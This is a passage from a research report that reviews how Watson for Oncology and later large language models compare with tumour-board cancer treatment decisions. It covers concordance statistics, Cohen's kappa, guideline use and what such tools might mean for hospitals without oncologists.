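Watson's rate of agreement with doctors varied widely between hospitals. Watson agreed with Manipal's board on 96.4% of 112 lung cancer cases, according to Business Insider's *Here's how often IBM's Watson agrees with doctors*. *Use of a cognitive computing system* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2017) reports agreement in 49% of 185 patients with advanced gastric cancer at Gachon. Doctors at Rigshospitalet in Copenhagen agreed with Watson in only about 33% of cases and dropped the project, according to Scientific American's reprint of the STAT investigation. The Danish results remained unpublished, so outsiders cannot check how the hospital defined agreement.

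Much of the disagreement at Gachon came from differences between Korean and American medicine. Korean doctors routinely treat gastric cancer with S-1, an oral chemotherapy that US doctors don't use. Korea's national insurance also did not cover trastuzumab with FOLFOX chemotherapy, a combination Watson recommended. *Concordance Rate between Clinicians and Watson for Oncology* (Choi, Chung and colleagues, 2019) later examined 65 gastric cancer patients at the same hospital. The table shows what happened in the 38 cases where Watson's green option and the final choice differed.

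| Watson's green option | What the board or patient chose | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chemotherapy with radiotherapy after surgery | S-1 alone | 13 |
| Capecitabine and oxaliplatin after surgery | S-1 alone | 6 |
| DCF or FOLFOX chemotherapy for metastatic cancer | Cisplatin with capecitabine or 5-FU | 11 |
| Ramucirumab and paclitaxel for recurrent cancer | FOLFOX again, or radiotherapy | 2 |
| Standard treatment | A clinical trial | 3 |
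| A biologic drug not covered by insurance | Patient refused because of the cost | 3 |

S-1 alone accounted for half of these disagreements. If orange options also count, agreement in this study was 87.7%, far above the 49% in the earlier one. The patients were different, but the method may also have raised agreement. Choi and colleagues write in one place that the board had already made its recommendations, and in another that it made the final decision after seeing Watson's options.

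A single missing regimen had a similar effect in Qingdao, China. *Concordance Between Watson for Oncology and a Multidisciplinary Clinical Decision-Making Team* (2020) reports 54.5% agreement for 235 gastric cancer patients. Another 55 of the 235 received S-1 with oxaliplatin, which Watson did not offer, and adding that combination would have raised agreement to 77.9%. But the researchers had excluded 63 patients whose cases Watson did not cover, which a generalist who depends on the software cannot do. Counting those patients as disagreements would lower the 54.5% to about 43%.

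Patients also differed. A hospital leader in Taipei said that his patients often received lower drug doses than Americans to limit side effects, so his oncologists would have to adjust Watson's advice. Zhou and colleagues describe a Chinese patient with both stage III lung cancer and active tuberculosis. Watson recommended chemotherapy and radiotherapy, which could have let the tuberculosis spread rapidly, so the doctors treated the infection first.

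Low agreement therefore didn't always mean bad advice. Watson recommended trastuzumab for HER2-positive breast cancer, for example, but some Chinese patients had chemotherapy first only because they could not afford the drug. The board could also be wrong, so high agreement didn't prove that the advice was good. At Manipal, Watson agreed with 73% of the board's breast cancer decisions from about two years earlier. When the board reviewed the same cases using current evidence, agreement rose to 90%, according to IBM. Watson may have been more up to date than the original decisions, but the rise also shows how much the agreement rate depends on when the board decides.

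In the Qingdao study, patients whose treatment matched Watson's advice lived an average of 30.0 months, compared with 16.4 months for the others. But every patient received the treatment the board chose, so the study did not test what happens when doctors follow Watson. The patients whose treatment didn't match were somewhat more likely to have metastases, and their doctors may have departed from standard treatment because the cases were difficult. Among patients with stage IV disease, survival did not differ significantly between the two groups.

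IBM's own staff doubted this research. In one presentation, Norden described the concordance studies as "designed in a way that makes negative findings unlikely". A more basic problem was that each study needed a tumour board for comparison, so none could take place in a hospital without specialists.

### Whether the advice improved decisions

A few studies looked at whether doctors changed their minds after seeing Watson's advice. *Physicians' Perceptions of and Satisfaction With Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Treatment* (Emani et al., 2022), an IBM-funded review, cites an Indian tumour board that changed 136 of 1,000 decisions. In 55% of those cases, Watson had supplied recent evidence about newer treatments. Even a full board could therefore find the tool useful, though the changes alone do not show that patients did better.

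McNamara, Goldberg and colleagues (2019), in *Differential impact of cognitive computing augmented by real world evidence*, tested doctors outside their usual field. At a cancer centre in New Jersey, three breast cancer specialists and ten oncologists who mainly treated other cancers chose treatments for women with breast cancer, first without Watson and then with it. This version also showed how doctors had treated similar patients elsewhere. The share of choices that Watson rated green or orange changed as follows:

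| | Without Watson | With Watson |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer specialists | 89.7% | 88.5% |
| Other oncologists | 75.5% | 95.3% |

The researchers used Watson's own ratings to mark the answers, so a doctor who copied its first choice every time would have scored 100%. The large gains for non-specialists and lack of gains for specialists fit what we would expect if the tool narrowed the decision gap, but this scoring makes them weak evidence that it did. With Watson's help, the other oncologists agreed with it more often than the breast cancer specialists did. These other oncologists may have accepted some advice that a specialist would have rejected, which would be a sign of automation bias.

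The specialists rejected some of Watson's recommendations. For a 77-year-old woman with a small tumour that had not spread to her lymph nodes, Watson recommended chemotherapy, while two of the three specialists chose hormone therapy. The study cannot show which treatment would have been better for her. Its authors included employees of IBM and of Cota, which supplied the data on similar patients. The non-specialists were still oncologists at a major cancer centre.

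### A hospital with no oncologists

UB Songdo Hospital in Ulaanbaatar, the capital of Mongolia, had no oncologists. In 2017 its doctors were following Watson's suggestions nearly 100% of the time, according to Nan Chen, who managed the Watson programme at Bumrungrad International Hospital in Thailand. His company was the majority owner of UB Songdo. Without Watson, generalists with little or no cancer training would have chosen the treatments themselves. "That is the kind of thing that IBM is dreaming about," Chen said. UB Songdo published no outcomes for its patients.

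The case for a tool like Watson is strongest in hospitals with few or no specialists, because doctors there have much to gain from it. When oncologists at Jupiter used Watson for a 73-year-old with lung cancer, it recommended a chemotherapy regimen they had already identified. A generalist might not have known about the regimen.

The same hospital also had the least protection against Watson's mistakes. As an invented example, suppose generalists on their own would choose a sound plan for 50 of every 100 patients, and Watson's advice is sound for 80. If the generalists follow every recommendation, 30 more patients get a sound plan, but all 20 unsound recommendations become treatment plans. Oncologists at a specialist centre who caught nine in ten of those mistakes would let only two through.

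If Watson's rule for one kind of patient were wrong, every such patient at UB Songdo would get the same wrong plan, and the staff might never notice the pattern.

In one example from Norden's slides, Watson recommended chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab carries a warning that it can cause fatal haemorrhage and that doctors should not give it to patients with serious bleeding. Memorial Sloan Kettering said it believed the case came from testing and did not involve a real patient, and the documents contain no reports of harm to patients. The hospital added that the tool was meant to support the treating physician's judgement, not replace it, but that judgement is a weak safeguard where there is no oncologist.

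Chen's figure is weak evidence of the quality of the advice. Doctors might follow every recommendation because the advice was excellent, or because they could not tell when it was bad. The figure is also surprisingly high, given that at Gachon, a large hospital in a much richer country, doctors chose a treatment other than Watson's green option in more than half of gastric cancer cases. UB Songdo may have counted orange options too, or its doctors may have had no alternative plan in mind.

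Local adaptation may also have helped. Chen said that UB Songdo benefited from a version modified at Bumrungrad, where oncologists followed Japanese guidelines for gastric cancer instead of American ones. Those oncologists saw little point in the changes, because the software then repeated their own advice. UB Songdo needed local advice more but had no oncologists to write it, so it relied on preferences from New York and Bangkok.

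### IBM's replies, the cost and the end of the product

IBM's answers to the charge of bias were inconsistent. Deborah DiSanzo, the head of its health division, said that the amount of data removed any bias, though the company later said she was talking about Watson in general. Andrew Seidman, one of Watson's main trainers at Memorial Sloan Kettering, acknowledged that the hospital's preferences shaped the advice. He called this "a very unapologetic bias" and argued that long experience was the next best thing to randomised trials. His defence is reasonable for patients like those in New York, but weaker where patients, drugs and insurance differ.

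The company also said hospitals could customise the system for local practice, drug supply and cost. By 2018 it had released 11 updates in a year, some of which added national guidelines.

Norden rejected the idea that IBM should have run a clinical trial before selling the product, pointing out that nobody runs randomised trials of parachutes. But the benefit of a parachute is obvious because almost everyone who falls from a plane without one dies, while the difference between two chemotherapy regimens is usually much smaller. In June 2017 he told IBM managers in his own slides that the system as designed was unlikely to improve costs, measures of quality or compliance with guidelines. He also warned that a rigorous study could be "embarrassing at best".

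Hospitals paid between $200 and $1,000 per patient, depending on how many IBM products they bought, so a hospital with 500 new cancer patients a year would pay $100,000 to $500,000. Some also paid for consultants, and linking the software to electronic records was expensive. Hospitals without that link had to enter more of the data by hand. Emani and colleagues report that collecting and entering the data at Manipal took about 20 minutes per patient at first and 12 minutes with practice, plus five to seven more for metastatic disease. Even at 12 minutes each, 500 patients would take 100 hours of staff time a year. A small hospital would have found both the fees and the staff time harder to cover than a large cancer centre.

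Customers gradually lost interest in Watson for Oncology. One doctor at Jupiter told IBM that the hospital had bought the product partly for marketing and could not use it for most cases. By June 2019, it was "quickly losing popularity" in Korean hospitals (Song, 2019, *Konyang University Hospital adds Watson for genomic data analysis*). IBM shelved it at the end of 2020 (Lohr, 2021, *What Ever Happened to IBM's Watson?*), and any hospital that depended on it would have needed another source of treatment advice. In January 2022, IBM agreed to sell much of its health business to the investment firm Francisco Partners (AuntMinnie, *IBM to sell Watson Health assets to private equity firm*).

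### What LLMs change

LLMs avoid several of Watson's weaknesses. Developers do not have to enter a preferred treatment for every scenario, so an LLM can discuss rare cancers that were not among the 13 Watson covered in 2018. A hospital can use retrieval to give an LLM the latest Korean or Chinese guideline instead of waiting for doctors in New York to update the system. A doctor can also explain that a patient has tuberculosis or that insurance will not pay for a drug, and ask for another plan. Kang could have asked an LLM why it recommended a taxane, although the explanation might not reflect how it reached that answer.

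An LLM can still favour treatments used in rich countries if its training text or the guidelines it retrieves come mostly from those countries. This bias may be harder to notice than it was with Watson, which IBM openly sold as trained by one American hospital. An LLM also is not automatically updated with the outcomes of a hospital's own patients, and it may not account for a drug being unavailable unless someone says so. Researchers still often judge LLMs by how often they agree with tumour boards, a measure that has the same limits as it did for Watson.

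Better advice would reduce the danger at a hospital like UB Songdo, but the hospital would still have no one to check it. In the invented example, an LLM that gave sound advice for 95 of every 100 patients would leave five with an unsound plan instead of 20, and the generalists would still have no reliable way to identify those five.

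## Studies comparing AI advice with tumour board decisions

Researchers test LLMs much as they tested Watson, by measuring how often the advice agrees with a tumour board's decision. Such studies are cheap, because a hospital already has records of what its board decided and can run a model on old cases without affecting any patient. Umihanic, Osmanovic and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Concordance Between ChatGPT and Multidisciplinary Teams in Breast Cancer Treatment*, followed the usual steps at a university hospital in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina:

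1. They selected 91 women with newly diagnosed breast cancer whose cases the board had discussed in 2023.
2. They wrote a short summary of each case without the board's decision. One example gave a woman's age, the size and type of her tumour, its hormone receptor and HER2 results, and the fact that she had no other illnesses.
3. They gave each summary to GPT-4 in a new chat and asked for a treatment.
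4. Four oncologists, two of them members of the board, rated how well the answer matched the board's plan, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree).

The average rating was 3.31, and between 11% and 13% of each oncologist's ratings were on the "disagree" side.

Other studies sort plans into categories, such as surgery or chemotherapy, and count exact matches. The choice of categories can greatly change the result. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 179 patients with stage II colon cancer in which 70.4% of ChatGPT-5's plans matched the board's. When the only choice was between chemotherapy after surgery and observation, agreement rose to 91.1%.

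### How much agreement comes from chance

A model can also score well simply because most patients in a study need the same treatment. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary Oncology*, Jo, Chong and colleagues (2026) gave four LLMs 107 cases from a South Korean hospital, mostly cancers of the pancreas and bile ducts. The models had to choose among surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy, active surveillance and further tests. GPT-4o's first answers agreed with the board most often, in 78 cases (73%).

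The board, however, had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107 patients, so a program that always answered "chemotherapy" would have agreed with it 72% of the time. GPT-4o agreed with the board on one more case than such a program would have, and the other three models agreed on fewer.

Cohen's kappa is a statistic that corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the agreement we would expect by chance, given how often the board and the model each choose each treatment:

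kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The board chose chemotherapy for 72% of patients, so the one-word program, which always outputs "chemotherapy", agrees with the board 72% of the time. The agreement expected by chance is also 0.72 × 1 = 0.72, so the program's kappa is (0.72 − 0.72) ÷ (1 − 0.72) = 0.

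GPT-4o agreed with the board on 72.9% of patients, and about 52.1% agreement would be expected by chance, so its kappa was (0.729 − 0.521) ÷ (1 − 0.521) = 0.434. Its chance agreement was lower than that of the program that always answers "chemotherapy" because GPT-4o did not choose chemotherapy for everyone. Unlike that program, GPT-4o identified some of the 25 patients for whom the board chose surgery.

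Two other studies allow the same check. *Assessment of Large Language Models in Colorectal Cancer Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making* (Farzaliyeva, Ramazanoglu and colleagues, 2026) tested two Google models on 300 patients in Ankara, Turkey. *Large Language Models for Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Decision-Making in Primary Liver Tumors* (Palzer, Genchev and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 100 newly diagnosed patients in Aachen, Germany. Half of the Aachen patients had bile duct cancer and half had hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. The "one-word program" column shows how often a program would agree with the board if it always gave the board's most common answer.

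| Study and cancer | Model | Agreement with board | One-word program | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jo and colleagues, pancreas and bile ducts | GPT-4o | 73% | 72% | 0.43 |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 49% | 72% | 0.12 |
| Palzer and colleagues, bile ducts | GPT-5.4 | 80% | 56% | 0.69 |
| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56% | 56% | 0.43 |
| Palzer and colleagues, hepatocellular | GPT-5.4 | 66% | 20% | 0.60 |
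| Same | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38% | 20% | 0.31 |
| Farzaliyeva and colleagues, colorectal | Gemini 2.5 with guidelines | 85% | 42% | 0.79 |
| Same | MedGemma without guidelines | 70–74% | 42% | 0.57–0.61 |

GPT-5.4's 66% agreement with the Aachen tumour board in hepatocellular carcinoma is a better result than GPT-4o's 73% in the Korean study, because the Aachen board spread its patients over nine kinds of treatment, which makes chance agreement less likely. Kappa corrects for chance agreement but still weights every disagreement equally, so a model that withholds a curative operation is penalised as much as one that asks for another scan.

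An LLM can also give different answers to the same question. Jo and colleagues put each case to each model four times. Gemini 3 Pro's answer differed from its first in 13% of the repeats, and GPT-4o's in 30%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with the board in 49% of cases on its first answer, but in 66% when the researchers used its most frequent answer and left out ties. A doctor who asks only once would get the less reliable answer. Asking several times could show that an answer is uncertain, although a model can also repeat the same mistake.

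### Guidelines and specialised tools

Several teams gave their models treatment guidelines. Farzaliyeva and colleagues put the US National Cancer Institute's treatment guidance for colon and rectal cancer into every prompt for Gemini 2.5, a general-purpose model. They ran MedGemma, which Google trained on medical material, on the hospital's own computer without guidelines because the text was too long for that set-up. Two board members who did not know which model had written each plan judged 7 of Gemini's 300 plans harmful, compared with 37 or 44 of MedGemma's, depending on how much randomness the researchers allowed in its answers.

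The difference was largest for patients who could do without chemotherapy. The board chose active surveillance for 84 patients. MedGemma, at its less random setting, recommended chemotherapy for 50 of them, and Gemini recommended it for eight. Guidelines that spell out who can skip chemotherapy could explain this difference, but Gemini may also be the stronger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the guidelines.

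Chinmay Jani of the University of Miami presented a lung cancer comparison at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology (ASCO) and described it in HMP Global Learning Network's *Artificial Intelligence in Oncology*. His team wrote 12 cases of stage IV lung cancer with an EGFR mutation, six about a patient's first treatment and six about the second. Each case had four possible treatments, and the team compared how AI tools ranked them with the opinions of five thoracic oncologists. ASCO's guideline tool, which runs on Gemini, reached about 80% agreement with the oncologists on first treatments and did better than Gemini alone. This suggests that the guidelines helped, though six cases are too few to measure how much.

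A model may depart from guidelines even when it has access to them. In *ChatGPT concordance with guidelines and tumour board treatment recommendations in gastrointestinal cancer*, Krollmann, Hunger and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the relevant guidelines and asked it what treatment 30 German patients should have after surgery for pancreatic, stomach or bowel cancer. They ran each case three times and took the majority answer. This answer fully matched the German guidelines in 21 cases, differed in a detail such as the length of treatment in four, and differed in the main treatment in five.

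GPT-5.4 and the hospital's tumour board each matched the guidelines in 21 of the 30 cases. Both followed them in 17 cases, and each followed them in four cases where the other did not. The equal totals don't show that GPT-5.4 was as good as the board, because the board may have had good reasons to depart from a guideline, such as a patient's frailty. The comparison also depended on one surgical oncologist's reading of the guidelines.

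The choice of model also matters. Babic and colleagues gave four LLMs the same melanoma guidelines, in the editions from the year of each patient's diagnosis, and tested them on 151 patients in Tuzla. Oncologists disagreed with about 6% of the recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5 Thinking, but with 19% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 21% of DeepSeek-V3.2's. The weaker answers mostly left out something important, and the researchers found no clearly invented facts.

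Specialised medical tools do not necessarily beat general-purpose ones. *AI-enabled clinical decision support in breast cancer care* (Freudenberg, Knitza and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatGPT-5 Thinking with two medical tools that use retrieval, OpenEvidence and Prof. Valmed, the second of which is a certified medical device in the European Union. Seven German breast cancer specialists ranked the answers to 20 invented cases without knowing which system had produced them, and they put ChatGPT first in 135 of 140 rankings. On a five-point scale, ChatGPT averaged between 4.2 and 4.4 for qualities such as safety and completeness, while the medical tools averaged between 2.3 and 2.9.

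Length may have influenced these ratings. ChatGPT's answers averaged 927 words, against 419 for Prof. Valmed and 322 for OpenEvidence, so they had more room for detail and were easy to recognise. ChatGPT also took over two and a half minutes per answer, compared with nine seconds for OpenEvidence. Still, the gap in scores is large, and in the lung cancer comparison ChatGPT ranked behind only ASCO's tool and ahead of OpenEvidence on first treatments. A strong general-purpose model with good guidelines is probably a better choice than a weaker model marketed as medical.

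### Where agreement falls

Agreement tends to be highest in early, standard cases. In the lung cancer comparison, the best tool's agreement fell from about 80% for first treatments to about 49% for second treatments. A second treatment depends on which drug the patient has had and how the tumour became resistant to it, and the evidence changes quickly. Jani compared 49% to a coin flip. It is about twice the rate expected from choosing at random among four options, but still too low for a doctor to rely on.

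The colorectal and German studies also report results by stage. The colorectal counts below are calculated from the study's published percentages. They use a stricter measure than the 85% above because the whole plan had to match.

| Stage | Gemini 2.5 with guidelines, against the board | MedGemma without guidelines, against the board | GPT-5.4 with guidelines, against German guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
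| I | 31 of 32 (97%) | 23 of 32 (72%) | 10 of 10 |
| II | 82 of 99 (83%) | 38 of 99 (38%) | 5 of 10 |
| III | 96 of 117 (82%) | 81 of 117 (69%) | 6 of 8 |
| IV | 36 of 52 (69%) | 29 of 52 (56%) | 0 of 2 |

Gemini's advice fully matched the board's decision in only 8 of 17 cases of colorectal cancer that had come back after treatment. In the Korean study of pancreatic and bile duct cancers, the odds that all four models missed the board's choice were about five times as high when the disease had recurred or was already under treatment.

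Stage alone does not explain the pattern. MedGemma did worst in stage II, and GPT-5.4 did worse in stage II than in stage III. Guidelines usually recommend chemotherapy after surgery for stage III colorectal cancer, but often leave the decision to the doctor in stage II. Models also did well in some advanced cases. Gemini chose palliative chemotherapy for 26 of the 28 colorectal patients for whom the board chose it. In Jo and colleagues' study, every model's first answer differed from the board's in 17 cases, but none of these were among the 31 patients whose tumours surgeons could not remove.

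A better explanation is that agreement falls when a patient has several reasonable options. If a pancreatic tumour clearly cannot be removed, chemotherapy is the obvious choice. If it touches a major blood vessel, one team might operate and another might start with drugs. Freudenberg and colleagues found no significant link between a case's difficulty and the ratings of the AI's answers. This does not necessarily contradict the explanation, because more than half of their specialists' difficulty ratings were "easy" or "very easy", and the specialists judged the quality of a plan instead of comparing it with one board's choice.

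Boards also disagree with one another in such cases. When eight Italian groups planned treatment for the same woman with lung cancer, no more than five chose the same plan. Low agreement between an AI and a board therefore overstates how often the AI is wrong, but it also means a generalist cannot treat one confident answer as the only sound plan.

AI tools agree with tumour boards most often on cases where a guideline gives a clear answer, which a generalist could in principle look up. The tools could still help with these cases, which are common, because a doctor who treats dozens of cancers may not know every guideline. But they are less dependable for the unusual decisions that generalists would most like to discuss with a specialist, which limits how much they could narrow the decision gap.

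An AI tool that leans towards palliative chemotherapy could be especially harmful in rural hospitals. Rural US patients with bowel cancer that has spread to the liver already receive potentially curative liver treatment less often than urban patients, and such a tool could widen that gap. The Ankara board chose surgery or another procedure for nine patients, but Gemini recommended palliative chemotherapy for six of them. In Aachen, the board gave six patients with bile duct cancer drugs to see whether surgery might become possible. GPT-5.4 agreed in only two of these cases, and it tended to treat patients with distant spread as incurable. These numbers are small, however, and GPT-5.4 agreed with 24 of the board's 28 decisions to operate on bile duct cancer.

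### Agreement and survival

Patient outcomes offer some evidence about which recommendations were better. In four bile duct cases, the Aachen board chose surgery, while GPT-5.4 advised against it or recommended other steps first. Surgeons removed the whole tumour in two patients, who were still alive at the latest follow-up. In the other two, surgeons found during the operation that they could not remove the tumour, and both patients later died. Following GPT-5.4's advice might have denied the first two patients a chance of cure and spared the other two an operation that did not help them.

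A much larger study compared LLM advice with the treatment that 13,614 Korean patients with hepatocellular carcinoma received between 2008 and 2020. The ASCO Post's *HCC* reports agreement of 32.7% for Gemini 2.0, 31.1% for ChatGPT-4o and 26.8% for Claude 3.5. The figures are lower than in Aachen partly because these were older models. The models also had no imaging data, and their advice was not compared with a tumour board's plan. Some patients were treated years before the guidelines that the models used were published.

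Among patients with early-stage cancer, those whose treatment matched ChatGPT-4o's advice died at a 26% lower rate than the others. Among patients with advanced cancer, those whose treatment matched died at a 65% higher rate. The pattern was similar for the other two models. These differences do not show that the advice helped or harmed patients, because nobody followed it. Doctors avoided curative treatment in early-stage patients with poor liver function, who were likely to die sooner anyway. In advanced disease, they more often treated the liver tumour directly in patients whose livers still worked well, although guidelines recommended drugs. The models' advice depended more on the tumour and less on the liver, so it often did not account for what had guided the doctors.

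### Tests of more recent models

Newer models do not always agree with boards more often than older ones. GPT-5.2 matched the Korean board in 68% of cases on its first answer, slightly less often than the older GPT-4o. In the melanoma study, ChatGPT-5 Thinking scored 3.30 out of 4 and ChatGPT-4o scored 3.26. These results may reflect the measure as much as the models, because if a model gave better advice than the board, that would count as disagreement.

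A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, avoids that problem by using a different standard. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models*, wrote software that turned NCCN guidelines into 1,586 questions about the next step in a patient's care. They added 419 colorectal cases from published reports and tested nine models, the newest from April 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest on the guideline questions, at 37.2%, and GPT-5.5 scored 30.2%. Across both sets, 42.1% of the questions were not answered correctly by any of the nine models.

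The models had most trouble deciding which part of a guideline applied. The best model was right 14% of the time when a patient's care required moving to another section, for example because breast cancer had spread to the brain, compared with about half the time when choosing between options within one section. A generalist who starts from the wrong diagnosis or stage could therefore get detailed advice that doesn't apply to the patient.

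These scores probably make the models look worse than they are. An answer had to match the expected one closely to count as correct. All nine models earned partial credit on more than half of the questions that none got right, although most of those answers contained little of what the scorers wanted. The published cases are also an odd standard, because journals favour unusual treatments and the "correct" answer was whatever the patient's doctors had done. Two oncologists who checked a sample agreed with 93% of the automatic marks. But without doctors' scores on the same questions, nobody can tell whether 37% is better or worse than a generalist would score.

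Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first on this benchmark but did much worse than GPT-5.4 in Aachen, mainly because it was more cautious. It requested more tests in 22 of the 50 bile duct cases, while the board did so in three, and each extra request counted as a disagreement. On the benchmark, by contrast, Zhang and colleagues say that about 84% of the guideline questions required the model to request more information before acting. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro acted too soon on about 21% of these guideline questions, compared with 4% to 8% for the other seven models.

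The better behaviour depends on the hospital. A board that has already gathered the test results gains little from a request for more, but a generalist may have overlooked a test, so the same request could prevent a serious mistake. It could also put the patient through a long journey and a delay for a test that would not change the treatment.

Companies have released stronger models since April 2026, so these scores are best read as a minimum for what current models can do.

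### Hospitals with fewer specialists and drugs

The Tuzla breast cancer study is useful because Bosnia and Herzegovina has few oncologists, perhaps 29 at the end of 2024. GPT-4's plans matched the board's best for tumours without hormone receptors and for standard chemotherapy before surgery. They matched less well when it was unclear whether a patient should have surgery or hormone therapy. The four oncologists did not always agree on how well the plans matched, with a kappa of only 0.31.

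In the melanoma study from the same hospital, the board chose surgery alone for 67.6% of patients, and almost half of the patients had only one realistic option. High agreement was therefore easier to achieve, and the disagreements between raters were more informative. Oncologists from hospitals with less access to drugs such as immunotherapy tended to rate recommendations as less usable, since a plan that was excellent elsewhere could be impossible to carry out at their hospital.

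A master's thesis at the University of Washington, *Assessing the Concordance Between AI and Oncologist Treatment Recommendations in Breast Cancer* (2025), tested Gukiza, a cancer tool from Hurone AI, on 21 patients from Kenyatta National Hospital in Nairobi. An expert panel rated treatment plans from Gukiza and from a team of oncologists, and the two sets of ratings were not significantly correlated. The panel rated more of the oncologists' plans acceptable or better, but the difference was not significant. With only 21 patients, the study could easily have missed a real difference. An AI-assisted check found that Gukiza's plans followed NCCN guidelines closely, but this is weak evidence because another AI tool might miss the same problems.

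Like the Watson studies, these comparisons still depended on specialists to supply the reference.

### What the case summary contributes

The AI also receives cases after specialists have done much of the work, such as running and interpreting the tests needed to stage a cancer. In the Korean study, the summaries included the findings of formal radiology and pathology reports. In Tuzla, the researchers excluded patients with incomplete records, as did Krollmann and colleagues in Germany.

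For example, a Monza board summary for the woman with lung cancer described at the start of this report would state that several groups of nodes contain cancer and that it has not spread beyond the chest. Her family doctor might know only that a scan shows a mass and enlarged nodes. An LLM could give sound advice from the board's summary but go wrong with the family doctor's information, unless it took into account that nobody had sampled the nodes.

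LLMs have difficulty identifying missing information. Zhang and colleagues included 348 questions whose correct answer was to ask for a specific missing fact, such as a gene test result. The best model got 24% right and GPT-5.5 got 13%, though the strict marking again lowers these figures.

The Aachen study gives some reason for optimism. Palzer and colleagues used the forms that doctors had filled in to register patients for the board, whether or not they were complete, and GPT-5.4 still reached 80% and 66% agreement. But doctors had prepared those forms for a university hospital's liver cancer board, with details that help to decide whether surgery is possible.

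Poorer patient summaries at rural hospitals could widen the decision gap. Suppose a tool gives sound advice for 85% of patients with complete summaries and 60% of those whose summaries lack an important result. If 10% of summaries are incomplete at a specialist centre and 40% at a rural hospital, the tool's advice would be sound for 82.5% of patients at the centre but only 75% at the rural hospital, which needs the tool more.

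Even with perfect summaries, agreement with a board would not show how much a generalist gains from the tool. A tool that agrees with the board on 80% of cases could greatly help doctors who would choose the board's plan in 50% of cases on their own, but be of little use to those who would already choose it in 85%. None of these studies recorded what a generalist would have chosen for the same patients, with or without the AI's advice.

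## Experiments with less specialised clinicians on written cases

Researchers can use written cases to compare generalists' decisions with and without a tool, because many doctors can assess the same invented patients without putting real ones at risk. But no published randomised trial appears to have compared generalists' choices of cancer treatment with and without an LLM. The most detailed oncology experiment compared an AI with doctors instead of letting them use it. Most trials in which doctors did use an AI covered chest pain, heart disease, stroke or general diagnosis, so they provide only indirect evidence about cancer.

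### AMIE against trainees and general oncologists

Palepu, Dhillon and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Large Language Models for Specialist-level Oncology Care*, tested AMIE, a Google research system built for medical conversations but not trained specifically on breast cancer. Three breast oncologists at Houston Methodist Hospital in Texas wrote 50 breast cancer cases, 30 about newly diagnosed patients and 20 about patients whose cancer had progressed despite treatment. For each case, AMIE drafted a plan, searched the web, critiqued the draft and revised it.

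Two internal medicine trainees, two first-year oncology fellows and two experienced general oncologists planned treatment for the same patients. Five breast cancer specialists rated all the plans. The table gives the share of favourable ratings on the main items.

| Item | AMIE | Internal medicine trainees | Oncology fellows | General oncologists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary includes all necessary information | 96% | 9% | 84% | 100% |
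| Follows the standard of care | 75% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Drug treatment before surgery | 78% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| Surgery | 91% | 70% | 74% | 100% |
| Radiotherapy after surgery | 90% | 28% | 23% | 100% |
| Chemotherapy after surgery | 77% | 58% | 64% | 100% |
| Hormone therapy after surgery | 87% | 1% | 0% | 100% |
| Order of treatments after surgery | 87% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Genetic testing | 87% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
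| Suits the patient's general fitness | 78% | 87% | 64% | 100% |
| Not harmful | 76% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| No invented facts | 97% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

AMIE's lead over the trainees and fellows was largest in hormone therapy and the order of treatments, which both depend on specialist knowledge. It did slightly worse than both groups on genetic testing. Its plans also left out drug doses and the length of radiotherapy, which a doctor would need before starting treatment.

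There are reasons to doubt the scores of 0% and 100%. Breast cancer specialists often disagree with one another, yet in this study they approved of everything the general oncologists wrote. Palepu and colleagues treated those oncologists' answers as the standard for comparison, which may partly explain the perfect marks. Each group had only two doctors, so a single habit, such as never mentioning hormone therapy, could bring a group's score close to zero. The specialists agreed with one another on AMIE's surgical plans but much less on whether its plans were harmful, so the 76% is uncertain too.

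The ranking is still informative because general oncologists treat most patients in US community practices. Copying every AMIE plan would have raised an internal medicine trainee's share of harmless plans from 0% to 76%, but lowered a general oncologist's from 100% to 76%. The tool could therefore improve care at a hospital with no oncologist and worsen it where there is already a good one.

The researchers tested neither possibility, because none of the six doctors used AMIE. They did have AMIE revise one doctor's answer from each of the three groups, all for the same case, and judged all three answers improved. These examples illustrate how the tool might help, but three answers to one case are too few to show how often it would.

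AMIE ran on PaLM 2, which Google has long since replaced, so the finding that it did worse than general oncologists may be out of date. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which OpenAI's o1, also no longer a new model, consistently did better than physicians, including on real emergency department cases. But even if a model outperforms doctors, it may not help them much when they use it.

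### What happened when doctors used the advice

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports a US trial with doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 doctors had an hour to diagnose up to six written cases, either with an LLM and the usual reference sources or with the usual sources alone. The median score was 76% with the LLM and 74% without it, a difference that chance could explain. The LLM alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

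*Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) cites a trial in which an LLM significantly improved doctors' decisions about managing patients, although doctors using the LLM did no better than the LLM alone.

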